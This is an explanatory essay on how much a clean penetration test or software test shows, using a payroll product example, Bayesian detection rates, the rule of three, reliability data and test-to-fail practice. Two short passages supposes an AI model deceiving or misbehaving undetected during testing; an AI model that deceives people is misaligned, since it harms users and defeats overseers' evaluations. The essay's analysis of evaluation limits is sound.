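# What a Clean Test Result Shows: Penetration Testing, Software Testing and the Absence of Flaws

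## What a clean test result is

A test result is clean when the test looked for flaws or failures in a system and reported none. Software companies often get clean results, both from automated checks that run overnight and from outside specialists hired for a few weeks. They then have to decide what to tell other people about these results.

Suppose a company that sells payroll software over the web hires a security firm to test it. Two testers spend two weeks trying to break in, and their report lists a few minor findings and no serious ones. A week later, a prospective customer who would put the salaries and bank details of 4,000 employees into the product asks in a questionnaire whether it is secure. The sales team would like to answer "yes" and attach the report. The report doesn't support that answer, even if the testers did excellent work.

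### Flaws, failures and the tests that look for them

Suppose the product has a page from which employees download their payslips. Each payslip's number appears in the web address, and the programmer forgot to make the page check that the payslip belongs to the person asking for it. That omission is a flaw, which is a defect in a system's design, code or configuration, whether or not it has caused any harm yet. (Reliability engineers usually say "fault".) If an employee mistypes a digit and sees a colleague's salary, that is a failure, an occasion on which the system behaves wrongly because something triggered a flaw. The flaw is also a vulnerability, meaning that an attacker can use it to break a security rule, in this case by stepping through the numbers to collect every salary in the firm. Many flaws, such as a formula that miscalculates overtime on 29 February, are not vulnerabilities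 because an attacker can't use them this way.

The overtime formula also shows why testers distinguish a flaw from a failure. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) call a fault dormant until it causes an error, meaning a wrong state somewhere in the system. Many errors never reach the outside, where a user would notice a failure. To find a flaw, a test therefore has to create the conditions that trigger it, the wrong state has to reach a place where it shows, and somebody has to recognise it as wrong. Testers who run ordinary timesheets through the product in June will never trigger the leap-day formula.

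Some definitions of vulnerability are wider than the one above. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the handling of security flaws, has a documentation entry called *Vulnerability* that defines the term as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy. The causes it lists include unexpected interactions between systems and changes in the environment. By that definition, the payroll product can become vulnerable without any change to its code, for instance if a customer connects it to a badly configured login service the month after testing ends.

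The company bought a penetration test, an authorized attempt to break into a system within an agreed scope and time. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collects several official definitions in its glossary entry *penetration testing*. In the most widely repeated one, assessors try to defeat a system's security features, "typically working under specific constraints." Under the constraints of this test, two people had ten working days, could test the web application but not the office network, and could not try to knock the service offline.

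A red team is a group that plays the adversary against an organization or system, usually to reach a goal rather than to work through a list of checks. Under the official US definition, in NIST's entry *red team*, the group emulates an adversary's capabilities against a whole enterprise to show what a successful attack would do and which defences work. A red team hired by the payroll company might try to get the salary file and never look at the payslip page, because phoning the help desk for a password is easier. Bishop (2007) notes in *About Penetration Testing*, however, that red teaming is sometimes called penetration testing.

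Fuzzing is automated testing that feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes or other errors. It needs no human ingenuity once it is running. A fuzzer testing the timesheet import feature could try millions of malformed files overnight. But a fuzzer that checks only for crashes would not catch the payslip flaw, however long it ran, because a page can show a payslip to the wrong person without crashing.

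A test's detection rate is the probability that it would find a flaw of a given kind if the flaw were there, so each test has a separate rate for each kind of flaw. For the payslip flaw, the crash-watching fuzzer's detection rate is about zero. A tester who holds two employee accounts and tries to open one employee's payslip from the other's login has a detection rate close to one. A tester without any account may never reach the page. According to a practitioner's post published by SANS, a security training organization, penetration tests of applications do well on configuration mistakes, information leaks, naïve login errors and injection (text typed into a form that the database then runs as a command). They do badly on design flaws, problems with behind-the-scenes encryption and concurrency bugs, which appear only when the timing of two operations conflicts. For those, the post recommends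 reviews of the design and code, or tools that analyse the code without running it. This rough ordering is one practitioner's judgement and comes without numbers.

A report with "no serious findings" may still list minor points, as the payroll report did. Its result is clean only for flaws above a severity threshold that somebody chose.

### Three claims that travel together

By the time the report reaches the customer, people are likely to be using it to support any of these:

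- The product meets a stated requirement.
- This test found no flaw.
- The product has no flaw.

Only one of the three claims, that the test found no flaw, is a direct observation. It describes what two people found in ten days, and it is true if they are honest. The other two claims are inferences, and one goes further beyond the evidence than the other.

Suppose the contract requires the product to lock an account after five wrong passwords. A tester enters five wrong passwords on three different accounts, and all three lock. Concluding that every account would lock goes only a little beyond what she saw, since the same code presumably handles them all. Now suppose the contract also says that no employee can ever see another employee's payslip. She can try some ways of doing it and watch them fail, but she cannot try every way. Irvine (2000), in *Security: Where Testing Fails*, traces the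 difficulty to this difference. Functional requirements specify what a system will do, whereas people concerned with security want assurance about what it will not do.

A product can meet its requirements and still have flaws, because the requirements themselves can be wrong. Avižienis and colleagues count it as a failure when a service follows its specification but the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. If a payroll specification lets every "manager" read every payslip, and the company calls anyone who approves a timesheet a manager, the product can pass every test against its specification and still show salaries to staff who shouldn't see them.

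The claim that no flaw exists is universal, so, as *SoK: Guarantees in Software Security* (2024) states, no amount of favourable evidence confirms that a system is secure. Part of the difficulty is that nobody has a full list of the properties a secure system needs, and people discover some of them only when an attacker exploits their absence.

Irvine gives an example of how far testing falls short here. An adversary has planted a secret login in a system, so that entering a particular eight-character user name and then a particular eight-character password gives complete control. The adversary has disguised both strings and hidden the code that checks for them in the sound card driver, where nobody investigating logins would look. A tester who can only type at the login screen faces about 10¹⁹ possible names and 10¹⁹ possible passwords, so ruling out this one trick takes 10³⁸ attempts. Irvine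 calculates that a billion machines, each making 10¹⁵ attempts a year, would need 10¹⁴ years, some 10,000 times the age of the universe. Even access to the source code doesn't guarantee that a tester will find such a trick. She cites Ken Thompson, who described in his Turing Award lecture how he put a trapdoor into the Unix operating system and altered the compiler (the program that turns source code into runnable code) so that no trace of it remained in the source of either.

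This is a worst case, because Irvine's adversary is hiding something on purpose. Nobody hid the payslip flaw, and a tester with two accounts could find it in a minute. Irvine's arithmetic shows that testers will never observe the absence of all flaws. But the customer needs something closer to the likelihood that a serious flaw remains after capable people have spent two weeks looking, and the arithmetic is very little help in estimating that.

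### Evidence, and the decision to accept the risk

Another problem is that the customer is asking the vendor for a decision as well as evidence. NIST's *Special Publication 800-12*, a handbook of computer security, distinguishes between the two. Testing produces evidence by running the system or attacking it. Functional tests check whether a feature works as required, and penetration tests check whether someone can get past the security.

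Verification, in the strict sense, uses analysis or proof to show that a system conforms to its specification. In the version Irvine describes, engineers write a mathematical model of the security policy, prove that the detailed specification conforms to the model, and then trace the code back to the specification. A proof can cover every input, which no practical test of a large system can do. But it covers only the system as the engineers modelled it, and the model probably doesn't include an administrator who leaves a default password in place. Irvine recommends this approach for the most critical systems. She warns that flaws may remain, but expects them to be extremely difficult to exploit.

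NIST uses "certification" to mean formal testing of a system or its parts against a written list of security requirements, normally by a reviewer who had no part in building what is being tested. A certificate is therefore the reviewer's claim that the system or part meets those requirements, and it does not cover anything the list leaves out.

In accreditation, a management official formally accepts that a system's security is adequate and accepts the remaining risk. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, a reference for people who write internet standards, says that the approving authority must determine that any residual risk (the risk from flaws that remain after testing and repair) is acceptable. The official learns nothing new about the software by signing. An accreditation can be sound even though everyone involved believes that flaws remain, because the official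 weighs those flaws against the system's purpose. That is why, as NIST points out, the same official may properly accredit a product for one environment and refuse it for another. The handbook also calls for officials to repeat the accreditation after major changes to the system, or once enough time has passed.

These are government terms, but Shirey notes that the ideas apply wherever managers have to accept responsibility for security risks. In the payroll case, that manager works for the customer. The vendor can provide evidence, but it cannot decide for the customer that the risk to 4,000 people's bank details is acceptable. NIST has a sensible list of questions to ask about someone else's evaluation, including how independent and competent the evaluators were, how rigorous and recent the testing was, and what they assumed about the threat. Even good answers leave the customer with what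 the handbook calls "a degree of confidence, not a true measure" of the system's security.

AI developers' test reports raise the same question about behaviour. A model's disposition, or propensity, is what it tends to do among the things it can do. A model may be able to write a misleading summary without tending to write one. When a developer reports that a model did not deceive anyone during testing, the reader, like the payroll customer, does not know how far that clean result extends to ordinary use.

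### Whether testing can show anything but insecurity

Practitioners disagree about how much the payroll report is worth, and some think it is worth almost nothing as evidence of security. Winder's *Penetration testing: an enterprise guide* ends with the view of Marcus Ranum, then chief security officer of Tenable Network Security. Ranum argues that a tester who breaks in has refuted the hypothesis "my network is secure", but a failure to break in doesn't confirm it. The most anyone can conclude is that the testers didn't find anything. Of a system's security, Ranum says, "you can only prove that it's vulnerable". He would rather call the exercise a penetration demonstration than a test.

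Geer and Harthorne (2002), in *Penetration Testing: A Duet*, explain that to show a system is secure, a tester would have to rule out every item on a complete list of possible insecurities. No such list exists, and they doubt that one can exist while technology keeps changing. They compare the tester to a doctor, who cannot prove that a patient has no hidden disease. Herley (2016), in *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, argues that if no observation can show that a system is secure, then none can show that a precaution was unnecessary, so precautions accumulate because no evidence can justify removing them.

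Other sources treat a clean result as informative, within limits. *NIST 800-53 CA-8*, part of the US government's catalogue of security controls as reproduced by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, says that penetration testing can determine a system's "degree of penetration resistance" within specified constraints such as time, resources and skills. Despite her figure of 10³⁸ attempts, Irvine holds that the assurance gained from one well-established method of penetration testing is directly proportional to the team's expertise. Bishop agrees with Ranum that testing never shows the absence of flaws in general, but he says testers can conclude that the specific flaws they looked for and didn't find are absent, and he thinks this gives some idea of the system's overall security. That is a little generous, since testers can miss a flaw they are looking for. Still, it answers part of Geer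 and Harthorne's objection, because knowing that skilled people worked through a list is useful even if the list is incomplete.

Part of the disagreement is about whether to buy penetration tests. In *Is Penetration Testing Worth it?*, his half of a published exchange with Ranum, Schneier (2007) rejects both the view of some experts that the tests are essential and the view of others that they are a waste of money. A company can accept all of Ranum's argument and still pay for a test, because any vulnerabilities the test finds are real and the company can fix them.

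Both camps accept that a successful attack refutes a claim of security and that an unsuccessful one doesn't prove it. They disagree about whether an unsuccessful attack is evidence of security, and here the comparison with the doctor counts against the sceptics. Doctors cannot prove that a patient is healthy, yet they order blood tests and act on negative results, because someone has measured how often the test catches the disease in people known to have it. The payroll company has no such figure for its two testers. Their clean report should reassure the customer a good deal about a payslip flaw if a test like theirs would catch it nine times in ten, but hardly at all if it would catch it one time in ten. Elementary statistics can supply the amount of reassurance once the detection rate is known, but the customer can't learn that rate from the report, which would look the same in either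 case.

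## What passed tests can prove, in logic and in statistics

In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1972), the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that programmers can use testing "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence!" Ranum's complaint about penetration tests is the same point applied to security.

The usual argument for it starts from the number of possible inputs. Suppose the payroll product has a function that multiplies hours worked by an hourly rate, each stored as a 32-bit number. There are 2⁶⁴ possible pairs, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. A computer that checked a million pairs a second would need about 585,000 years to check them all. Any practical test therefore leaves out nearly all of the pairs, and logic alone can't rule out an error on one of those.

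Dijkstra's statement is false if taken literally, though, and *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that he discussed exceptions in the same work. If a function has few enough possible inputs, a tester can try them all. For example, the payroll product must decide whether a given date is 29 February, and there are about 7.3 million dates within 10,000 years of today. Testing them all at a million a second takes about seven seconds, and if every answer is right, the function has no flaw for those dates. This works only if the tester has a reliable source of right answers and the function depends on nothing except the date.

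A few tests can even settle infinitely many cases if someone has first proved something about the program. Suppose an engineer reads the code and proves that, below the overtime threshold, the program always calculates pay as a fixed sum plus a fixed multiple of the hours. Two points determine a straight line, so, rounding aside, two correct answers for different numbers of hours prove that all the others below the threshold are correct too. (For a polynomial of degree d, it takes d + 1 answers.) Two answers are enough only because the engineer's proof rules out a special case hidden somewhere in the code.

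Nobody can do this for a whole payroll system, so the customer has to settle for a probability.

### What a clean result does to the odds

Suppose the customer thinks there is a 50% chance that the product has a serious flaw of the kind the testers looked for. Imagine 100 products like it, 50 of them flawed. If the test's detection rate is 60%, it catches 30 of the flawed products, and the other 20 get clean results along with the 50 sound ones. So 20 of the 70 products with clean results are flawed, or 29%. If the detection rate is 10%, the test catches five, and 45 of the 95 products with clean results are flawed, or 47%.

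This is Bayes' rule, which gives the new probability of a claim once evidence comes in. If P is the probability of a flaw before the test and d is the detection rate, then, for a test that never reports a flaw that isn't there:

probability of a flaw after a clean result = P(1 − d) / [P(1 − d) + (1 − P)]

The formula settles part of the disagreement between Ranum and his critics. A clean result is evidence of security whenever the detection rate is above zero, but at a rate of 10% it lowers the customer's estimate of the chance of a flaw by only three percentage points. The customer's initial estimate also matters. A customer who started at 90%, perhaps because the vendor's last two products had many flaws, would still be at 78% after a clean result from the better test.

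Hiring a second firm helps only if it can find flaws that the first would miss. If it also has a 60% detection rate, and its misses are independent of the first firm's, two clean results lower the probability of a flaw from 50% to 14%. If it uses the same tools and misses the same flaws, the probability stays at 29%.

Someone has to measure human testers' detection rate, for example by having them test a positive control (a system known to contain the flaw). When the tests are a random sample of ordinary use, one can instead calculate the detection rate from how often the flaw causes failures.

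### The rule of three

Software can have a failure probability even though a program doesn't wear out and normally gives the same answer every time under identical conditions. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, explain that the randomness comes from the outside world, which supplies the inputs. If a proportion p of the inputs in the operational profile (the distribution of inputs in real use) cause a failure, each input drawn from it has probability p of causing one.

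The probability that n independent inputs all pass is therefore (1 − p)ⁿ, and the detection rate of the whole batch is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. To get an upper bound on p after n passes and no failures, find the value of p that would have given the batch only a 5% chance of coming out clean:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If a tester draws 3,000 payslip requests at random from a typical month's use, and the product handles all of them correctly, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about one in 1,000. For a customer whose 4,000 employees each download one payslip a month, a failure rate at that bound would mean about four failures a month.

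The "95%" means that if the true failure rate were higher than one in 1,000, fewer than one in twenty such batches would have come out clean. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the rate is below one in 1,000, because that probability would also depend on what the customer believed before the tests.

The bound also depends on the tests meeting the derivation's assumptions. Running one request 3,000 times counts as a single test. If the sample comes from June, the bound doesn't apply to February. Somebody has to notice any wrong answers, and the program must not change after the tests. The same arithmetic and conditions apply when an AI developer runs a model through n test conversations and sees no bad behaviour.

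### A billion hours

For a system that runs continuously, testers can count hours instead of inputs, and T hours without a failure give an upper bound of 3/T failures per hour. This method is adequate for many purposes, but it cannot realistically verify the requirements that engineers set for the most dangerous systems.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites the best-known requirement, that civil transport aircraft should have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation, though officially the figure excluded software faults. The requirement is understandable, because by Littlewood and Strigini's estimate, even that rate gives a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, from just one of the many critical systems on board. But setting 3/T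 equal to one in a billion gives T = 3 billion hours, so a test would have to run for about 340,000 years without a failure, or 340 years with 1,000 copies running in parallel.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, got equally discouraging numbers when they calculated how long testers should expect to wait for one failure. They assumed a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, which is ten times as strict as one in a billion per hour. The expected wait is 1.14 million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000 at once, and they say testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

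Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the problem. One is a reliability growth model, which extrapolates from how failures become rarer as programmers remove bugs. They applied such a model to data from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. In one program, the failure probability per input was 0.98 with one bug removed and about 0.0008 with six removed. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation requirement after programmers removed 23 bugs. But the 23rd bug would cause failures so rarely that testers would need about 340,000 years to see one. For the five other programs, the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear. These estimates generously assume that the trend holds far beyond the data.

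The other way is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and use the majority output. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and they fail independently, then two or more fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this is partly because some inputs are harder than others, so if one team gets an input wrong, another team is more likely to get it wrong too.

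Testing can't show that the versions fail independently either. In Butler and Finelli's example, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failures. An engineer who took that as proof of independence would calculate a failure rate more than 300 times too low.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive few inputs. A system that receives one input a day can get through many days' work in a short test. If each test took a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure would fall from over a million years to 1.3 years. They regard this as little use for aircraft, whose control software handles ten or more inputs a second. It is more promising for a system that acts only in an emergency, such as one that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Littlewood and Strigini cite British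 nuclear guidelines under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, 30,000 clean, realistic demands would support that figure, which is a lot of work but possible.

### Bringing in other evidence

Engineers usually know something about a program before they test it, such as that a careful team wrote it or that someone has proved parts of it correct. Littlewood and Strigini therefore prefer a Bayesian calculation, which combines the test results with what the engineers already believed.

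They begin with an observer who has no useful prior beliefs. After T hours without a failure, this observer's probability that the program will survive another t hours is T/(T + t). A thousand clean hours therefore give a 50% chance of another thousand, but only a 9% chance of another ten thousand. (Under the same assumptions, the probability that the failure rate is below 3/T is 95%, so the common misreading of the rule of three is correct in this case.) Much more confidence than this has to come from what the observer believed before the test. In one of their examples, an observer will test for only 1,000 hours but wants to conclude that the program will probably run for a million. That observer essentially has to believe it already.

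Littlewood and Strigini doubt that other evidence can justify such strong beliefs. Suppose a development method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in all eight projects that used it. With no prior knowledge of the method's success rate, the probability that the ninth project will succeed is (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 90%. That is far below the confidence needed for a billion-hour requirement, and few methods have a record even that good.

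Conservative Bayesian inference is a later method for handling this problem. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can honestly provide. In the conservative version, the assessor commits only to a statement that the evidence supports, such as "there is at least a 50% chance that this program has no flaw that could make it fail". They then take the most pessimistic set of beliefs consistent with that statement and update it on the clean test.

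Suppose an observer gives a 50% probability to the program being perfect and 50% to it having one particular failure rate. If y is the chance that a program with that failure rate runs for T hours without failing, then after T clean hours the probability of surviving T more is (1 + y²)/(1 + y). This is at least about 83% whatever the failure rate, compared with 50% for the observer who started from ignorance. For a further period ten times as long as the test, the lowest possible probability is about 60%, compared with 9%. However long the further period is, the probability never falls below the 50% originally given to perfection.

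That is a large improvement, but the billion-hour requirement is still untestable. The program would have to run for about 280 million hours, or 32,000 years, without failure to bring the worst-case probability of a failure in the next hour down to one in a billion. The assessor also has to justify the 50%. In a short retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue that good development practice is better evidence for this "probability of perfection" than for any particular failure rate. But they complain that nobody keeps the records needed to estimate it, such as how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

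They found their original conclusion still valid after 20 years, with some changes. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so more of the doubt now concerned whether the simulation was realistic and whether the test could detect wrong answers. They also rejected a common claim by people citing them that they had set a universal limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone will pay for.

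Standards bodies have not agreed on what to do about this. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, most strongly for the most critical systems. The avionics guidance, it reports, offers no help with models that predict reliability from development data, because their results did not deserve confidence. Some practitioners whom Littlewood and Strigini respect would drop the numbers. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the doubt remains whether or not anyone puts a number on it, which seems right.

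### Rare flaws in nine IBM products

How much a clean test reveals also depends on whether real flaws tend to cause frequent failures or rare ones. Edward Adams of IBM published the classic data on this in 1984. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*, report that he examined every failure report for nine of the company's most widely used products over several years and traced each failure to its origin. They reprint his distribution, averaged here over the nine products:

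| How often one user would meet the failure | Share of fixes | Share of all failures a typical user would see |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| Once in 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| Once in 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| Once in 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| Once in 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| Once in 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| Once in 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| Once in 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

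More than 60% of the fixes were for flaws that caused about 3% of the failures, while 1.4% were for flaws that caused more than half. The nine products were very different, yet in each one the class of flaws that caused failures least often made up between 31% and 34% of the total.

By these figures, a tester who runs one of these products for a year under realistic use has about a 47% chance of triggering a given flaw from the bottom row, but only a 0.02% chance of triggering a given flaw from the top row. A clean year is therefore good evidence against the flaws that would annoy users most, and almost no evidence against the most numerous kind. Even so, a vendor with 100,000 customers would see about 20 failures a year from a single 5,000-year flaw.

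Cobb and Mills conclude that testers should draw their tests from expected use. They calculate that this is 21 times more effective at lengthening the average time between failures than coverage testing. Coverage testing tries to exercise every path through the code, and is as likely to find a rare failure as a common one. Cobb and Mills were promoting Cleanroom, a development method built around usage testing, but the table supports their conclusion if the goal is fewer failures for ordinary users. They also report Adams's finding that most of the failures came from earlier attempts to fix other failures, so a clean result may no longer hold after the next repair.

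The evidence is old and there isn't much of it. One contributor to the mailing-list discussion *What do we know about software reliability?* calls the data set "tiny", but adds that it is one of the few public ones with records of how much people used the software. IBM had those records because it charged customers by machine usage.

### Attackers choose the input

The web page *metrics programs*, which also discusses Adams's results, calls most leftover faults benign because they will very rarely cause failures in operation. That is reasonable when the concern is accidents but mistaken when it is attacks, because how often a flaw causes failures depends on the input, and attackers enter different input from ordinary users.

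In the payroll product, employees nearly always reach their payslips by clicking a link. Suppose one request in a million contains a mistyped number that brings up a colleague's payslip. A test of 3,000 ordinary requests has about a 0.3% chance of exposing the flaw, so it will almost certainly come out clean, and the tester will correctly report that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. If an employee then starts changing the number on purpose, nearly every request she sends will bring up someone else's payslip. For her the failure rate is close to 100%, even though the code hasn't changed since the test.

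The test measured the share of ordinary use that triggers a flaw. An attacker who has found one input that triggers it can send that input every time, so the flaw's rarity in ordinary use no longer protects anyone. Littlewood and Strigini make this point more generally, without mentioning attackers. A reliability figure describes a program in a particular environment, and they knew of no way to test in one environment and predict reliability in another. Irvine's planted login is the extreme case, since random typing would almost never trigger it, but the person who planted it gets in on the first try.

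A low failure rate offers some protection against an attacker who can only send ordinary traffic and hope to trigger a flaw. But many attackers can read the code or study how the product responds to one attempt before choosing the next.

The rule of three would apply to attacks if testers could draw a random sample from everything that future attackers will try. Nobody has that list, and attackers change their methods when the old ones stop working. A fuzzer doesn't solve this problem because it samples from its own distribution, though its record of discoveries can be used for other kinds of estimate. The two testers also can't count their ten days of attempts as n independent trials, because they chose each attempt based on the result of the last one. The customer therefore has to go back to Bayes' rule and ask for these testers' detection rate for each kind of flaw. The tester with two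 accounts is far more likely to find the payslip flaw than 3,000 random requests are.

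## Testing to pass and testing to fail

The tester with two accounts tries to do something the product should forbid, while the 3,000 random requests repeat what employees normally do. Testers call the first approach test-to-fail, which tries to make a system break, and the second test-to-pass, which checks whether a system does what it should under expected conditions. Ron Patton's textbook introduces both terms to new testers in *Testing the Software with Blinders On*, a chapter about testing a program without seeing its code.

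### Ten tests of one feature

Suppose the payroll company adds a feature that lets employees draw their wages before payday. According to the specification, an employee may ask for any amount up to the wages she has earned so far. The product then sends the money to her bank and subtracts it from her balance. For an employee who has earned $500, a tester who wants to confirm this might try the following:

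1. Ask for $100. The bank receives $100 and the balance falls to $400.
2. Ask for the full $500. The balance falls to zero.
3. Ask for $49.50. The product handles the cents correctly.
4. Ask for $501. The product refuses.
5. Ask for $100 on Monday and $100 on Thursday. The next payslip is $200 lower.

The feature could pass all five of these tests and still have five serious flaws, which a tester would find only by trying to break it:

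| Test-to-fail | What happens if the flaw is there |
|---|---|
| Ask for −$100 | The code checks only that the amount is no larger than the balance. It accepts the request, and subtracting a negative number raises the balance to $600. |
| Send two requests for $500 at the same instant | Each request checks the balance before the other has reduced it, and the bank pays out $1,000. |
| Put a colleague's employee number in the request | The code doesn't check who is asking, and takes the money from the colleague's balance. |
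| Ask for $0.005 | The payment rounds up to one cent. The new balance, $499.995, also rounds up, to $500. The employee gains a cent and can repeat the request all night. |
| Cut the connection just after the bank accepts the payment | The product never records the payment, so the employee can draw the same wages again. |

More tests like the first five, with other amounts between $1 and $500, would be very unlikely to expose any of these flaws. A test-to-pass can use a forbidden input, such as the request for $501, as long as the specification mentions it. The tests in the table come from asking what the programmer might have forgotten.

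### Myers's definition of success

Glenford Myers made the best-known case for test-to-fail in *The Art of Software Testing*, where he defined testing as "the process of executing a program with the intent of finding errors." He complained that most programmers think the purpose of testing is to show that a program works, and he called such definitions "upside-down". He argued that testing should add value to a program by finding errors so that they can be removed. The tester should therefore start by assuming that the program contains errors, which is true of almost any program.

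He also argued that because people are goal-oriented, testers who set out to show that a program has no errors will unconsciously choose inputs that are unlikely to make it fail.

On this view, a test succeeds when it reveals an error. The two testers who found nothing serious in the payroll product therefore spent most of their ten days on unsuccessful tests, though their client was presumably pleased with the result.

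### Experiments with testers

*Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective* (Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues, 1994) reports two experiments on the tendency that Myers described. People with varying expertise tested software against its specification. The researchers found substantial evidence of a positive test strategy, which means choosing tests to confirm a hypothesis, in this case that the program works. In their studies of this bias, testers ran about four times as many tests designed to show that the program worked as tests that challenged it. Experts were less biased than novices. More complete specifications may also have reduced the bias, but only one of the two experiments supported that.

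Confirming tests are useful because they are good at finding the few flaws that caused most of the failures in Adams's data. Still, a ratio of four to one seems too high. *Effects of Negative Testing on TDD* (2013) reports that academic experiments found the same bias in test-driven development, in which programmers write the tests before the code. In one experiment, 29% of these programmers' tests were negative, meaning they tried things the specification didn't mention. Those tests accounted for 65% of the group's total score for test quality, so on average each contributed about four and a half times as much as one of the others.

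The results also depend on who does the testing. In 1978 Myers had 59 highly experienced professionals test a small program with known errors, using seven methods. Reading through the code in a group was as effective as running the program. The methods that did best on errors found and on cost had two people test separately and then pool their findings, as one would expect if different people miss different errors. Individuals varied widely in how much they found, so one tester's detection rate may be a poor estimate of another's, even if both use the same method.

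Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, reused Myers's program in a larger experiment, which a journal published in 1987. They recruited 42 students and 32 professional programmers from NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation. The four programs in the experiment contained 34 known faults, some of them original and some planted. Each participant tested three programs and used a different technique on each:

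- **Code reading:** work out from the code what the program does, without running it, and compare that with the specification.
- **Functional testing:** choose inputs from the specification, without seeing the code.
- **Structural testing:** read the code, choose inputs that make every statement run, and then compare the output with the specification.

The professionals found 1.24 more faults per program by reading code than the average for the other two techniques, although they mainly used functional testing at work and the code had no comments. They found 1.11 more faults with functional testing than with structural testing. Structural testing also did worst in one group of students, while in the other group the three techniques were about equal.

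Basili and Selby secretly recorded every input, so they could check which faults had produced visibly wrong output. The participants noticed only 70.3% of those faults. The professionals also estimated what share of the faults they had found. The code readers' estimates were fairly good, with a correlation of 0.79 with the true share, but the functional testers' estimates had no relationship to it. The programs were small and the experiment is 40 years old, so the exact figures probably don't carry over to a modern web application. But a customer who wants to know a test's detection rate shouldn't rely on the testers' own estimates.

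### Why release gates count passes

A release gate is a set of conditions that a new version must meet before it goes out. Test-to-pass suits a gate because it is a finite list of tests with known right answers, so the release manager can get a yes or a no before the release is due.

Test-to-fail has no natural end. In *Incomplete Testing*, Kaner (2007) considers a field that accepts whole numbers from 1 to 1,000. Testing every invalid input would mean trying every number below 1, every number above 1,000, every fraction and everything that isn't a number. A tester might reasonably settle for −1, 0 and 1,001, but some programs fail only on an entry like 999999999999999, which has too many characters. In a post on penetration testing, the security vendor Synopsys asks how many tests to run before giving up and declaring a program "secure enough".

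The main difficulty with Myers's definition, under which a test succeeds only when it finds an error, is that a company following it strictly could never release anything. Finding an error is a reason to delay the release, and finding none is only a reason to try harder. The company also needs to know that the product pays people the right amount, which nobody learns by attacking it. SWEBOK's *Software Testing*, part of a guide to what software engineers should know, accordingly defines testing as verifying that a program "provides expected behaviors on a finite set of test cases".

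Tests that pass are also useful after the first run. EvilTester's *Finding Faults with Software Testing* (2002), a practitioner's essay, objects that a test which finds nothing "was only unsuccessful this time". The next change to the software may make it fail, so teams keep their old tests in a regression suite and rerun them after every change. A clean run is good evidence that the change did not break anything the suite checks, which matters because, as Adams found, repairs cause so many failures. But since the team has already fixed the flaws these tests can find, a clean run is poor evidence that few flaws remain.

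In an acceptance test, the customer, or someone acting for the customer, checks that the product does what the contract requires, such as locking an account after five wrong passwords. If the product passes, the customer has good reason to pay for it.

Old Dominion University's lecture notes *Testing* call it "a bit silly" to count only tests that reveal a fault as successful when large numbers of tests have run without failure. This criticism is fair if the tests meet the conditions for the rule of three, but a thousand reruns of one regression suite do not meet them.

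Myers's advice is better for choosing tests than for deciding when to release. A company can use it for both only if it sets a stopping rule before testing begins, such as ten working days or a fixed list of attacks. The company can then release the software only if two people spend ten days trying to steal wages and fail. This gives the manager a yes or no answer, but not the testers' detection rate.

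### What coverage predicts

Many gates also set a coverage target, such as requiring the tests to run at least 80% of the program's statements. Coverage shows which code the tests never run, and therefore where they can't find flaws. But a test can run a statement without checking that the result is right. Coverage is also a poor guide to missing code. The programmer of the payslip page left out a check, so the tests could run every line of the page without exposing the flaw.

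Basili and Selby's data fit this. In 44% of cases, people using structural testing found none of a program's faults of omission. The functional and structural testers ran 97% of the statements on average, and their coverage did not correlate with the number of faults they found. The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because coverage varies little when nearly everyone's is high.

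Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, studied a much wider range. They took the developers' own tests for five open-source Java programs, the largest with 724,000 lines of code, and drew 31,000 smaller suites from them at random, each with between 3 and 3,000 tests. They measured effectiveness by counting how many small artificial faults each suite caught, a method called mutation testing.

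Inozemtseva and Holmes found that test suites with higher coverage generally caught more faults, but those suites also contained more tests. When they compared only suites of the same size, the correlation between coverage and fault detection always fell, typically to a low to moderate level. For Joda Time, a library that handles dates, it fell from at least 0.80 to about zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, which is still useful. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted fault detection no better than simple ones, including one very similar to the kind that US aviation rules require for the most critical software. They concluded that developers should use coverage to find under-tested code, but not as a target.

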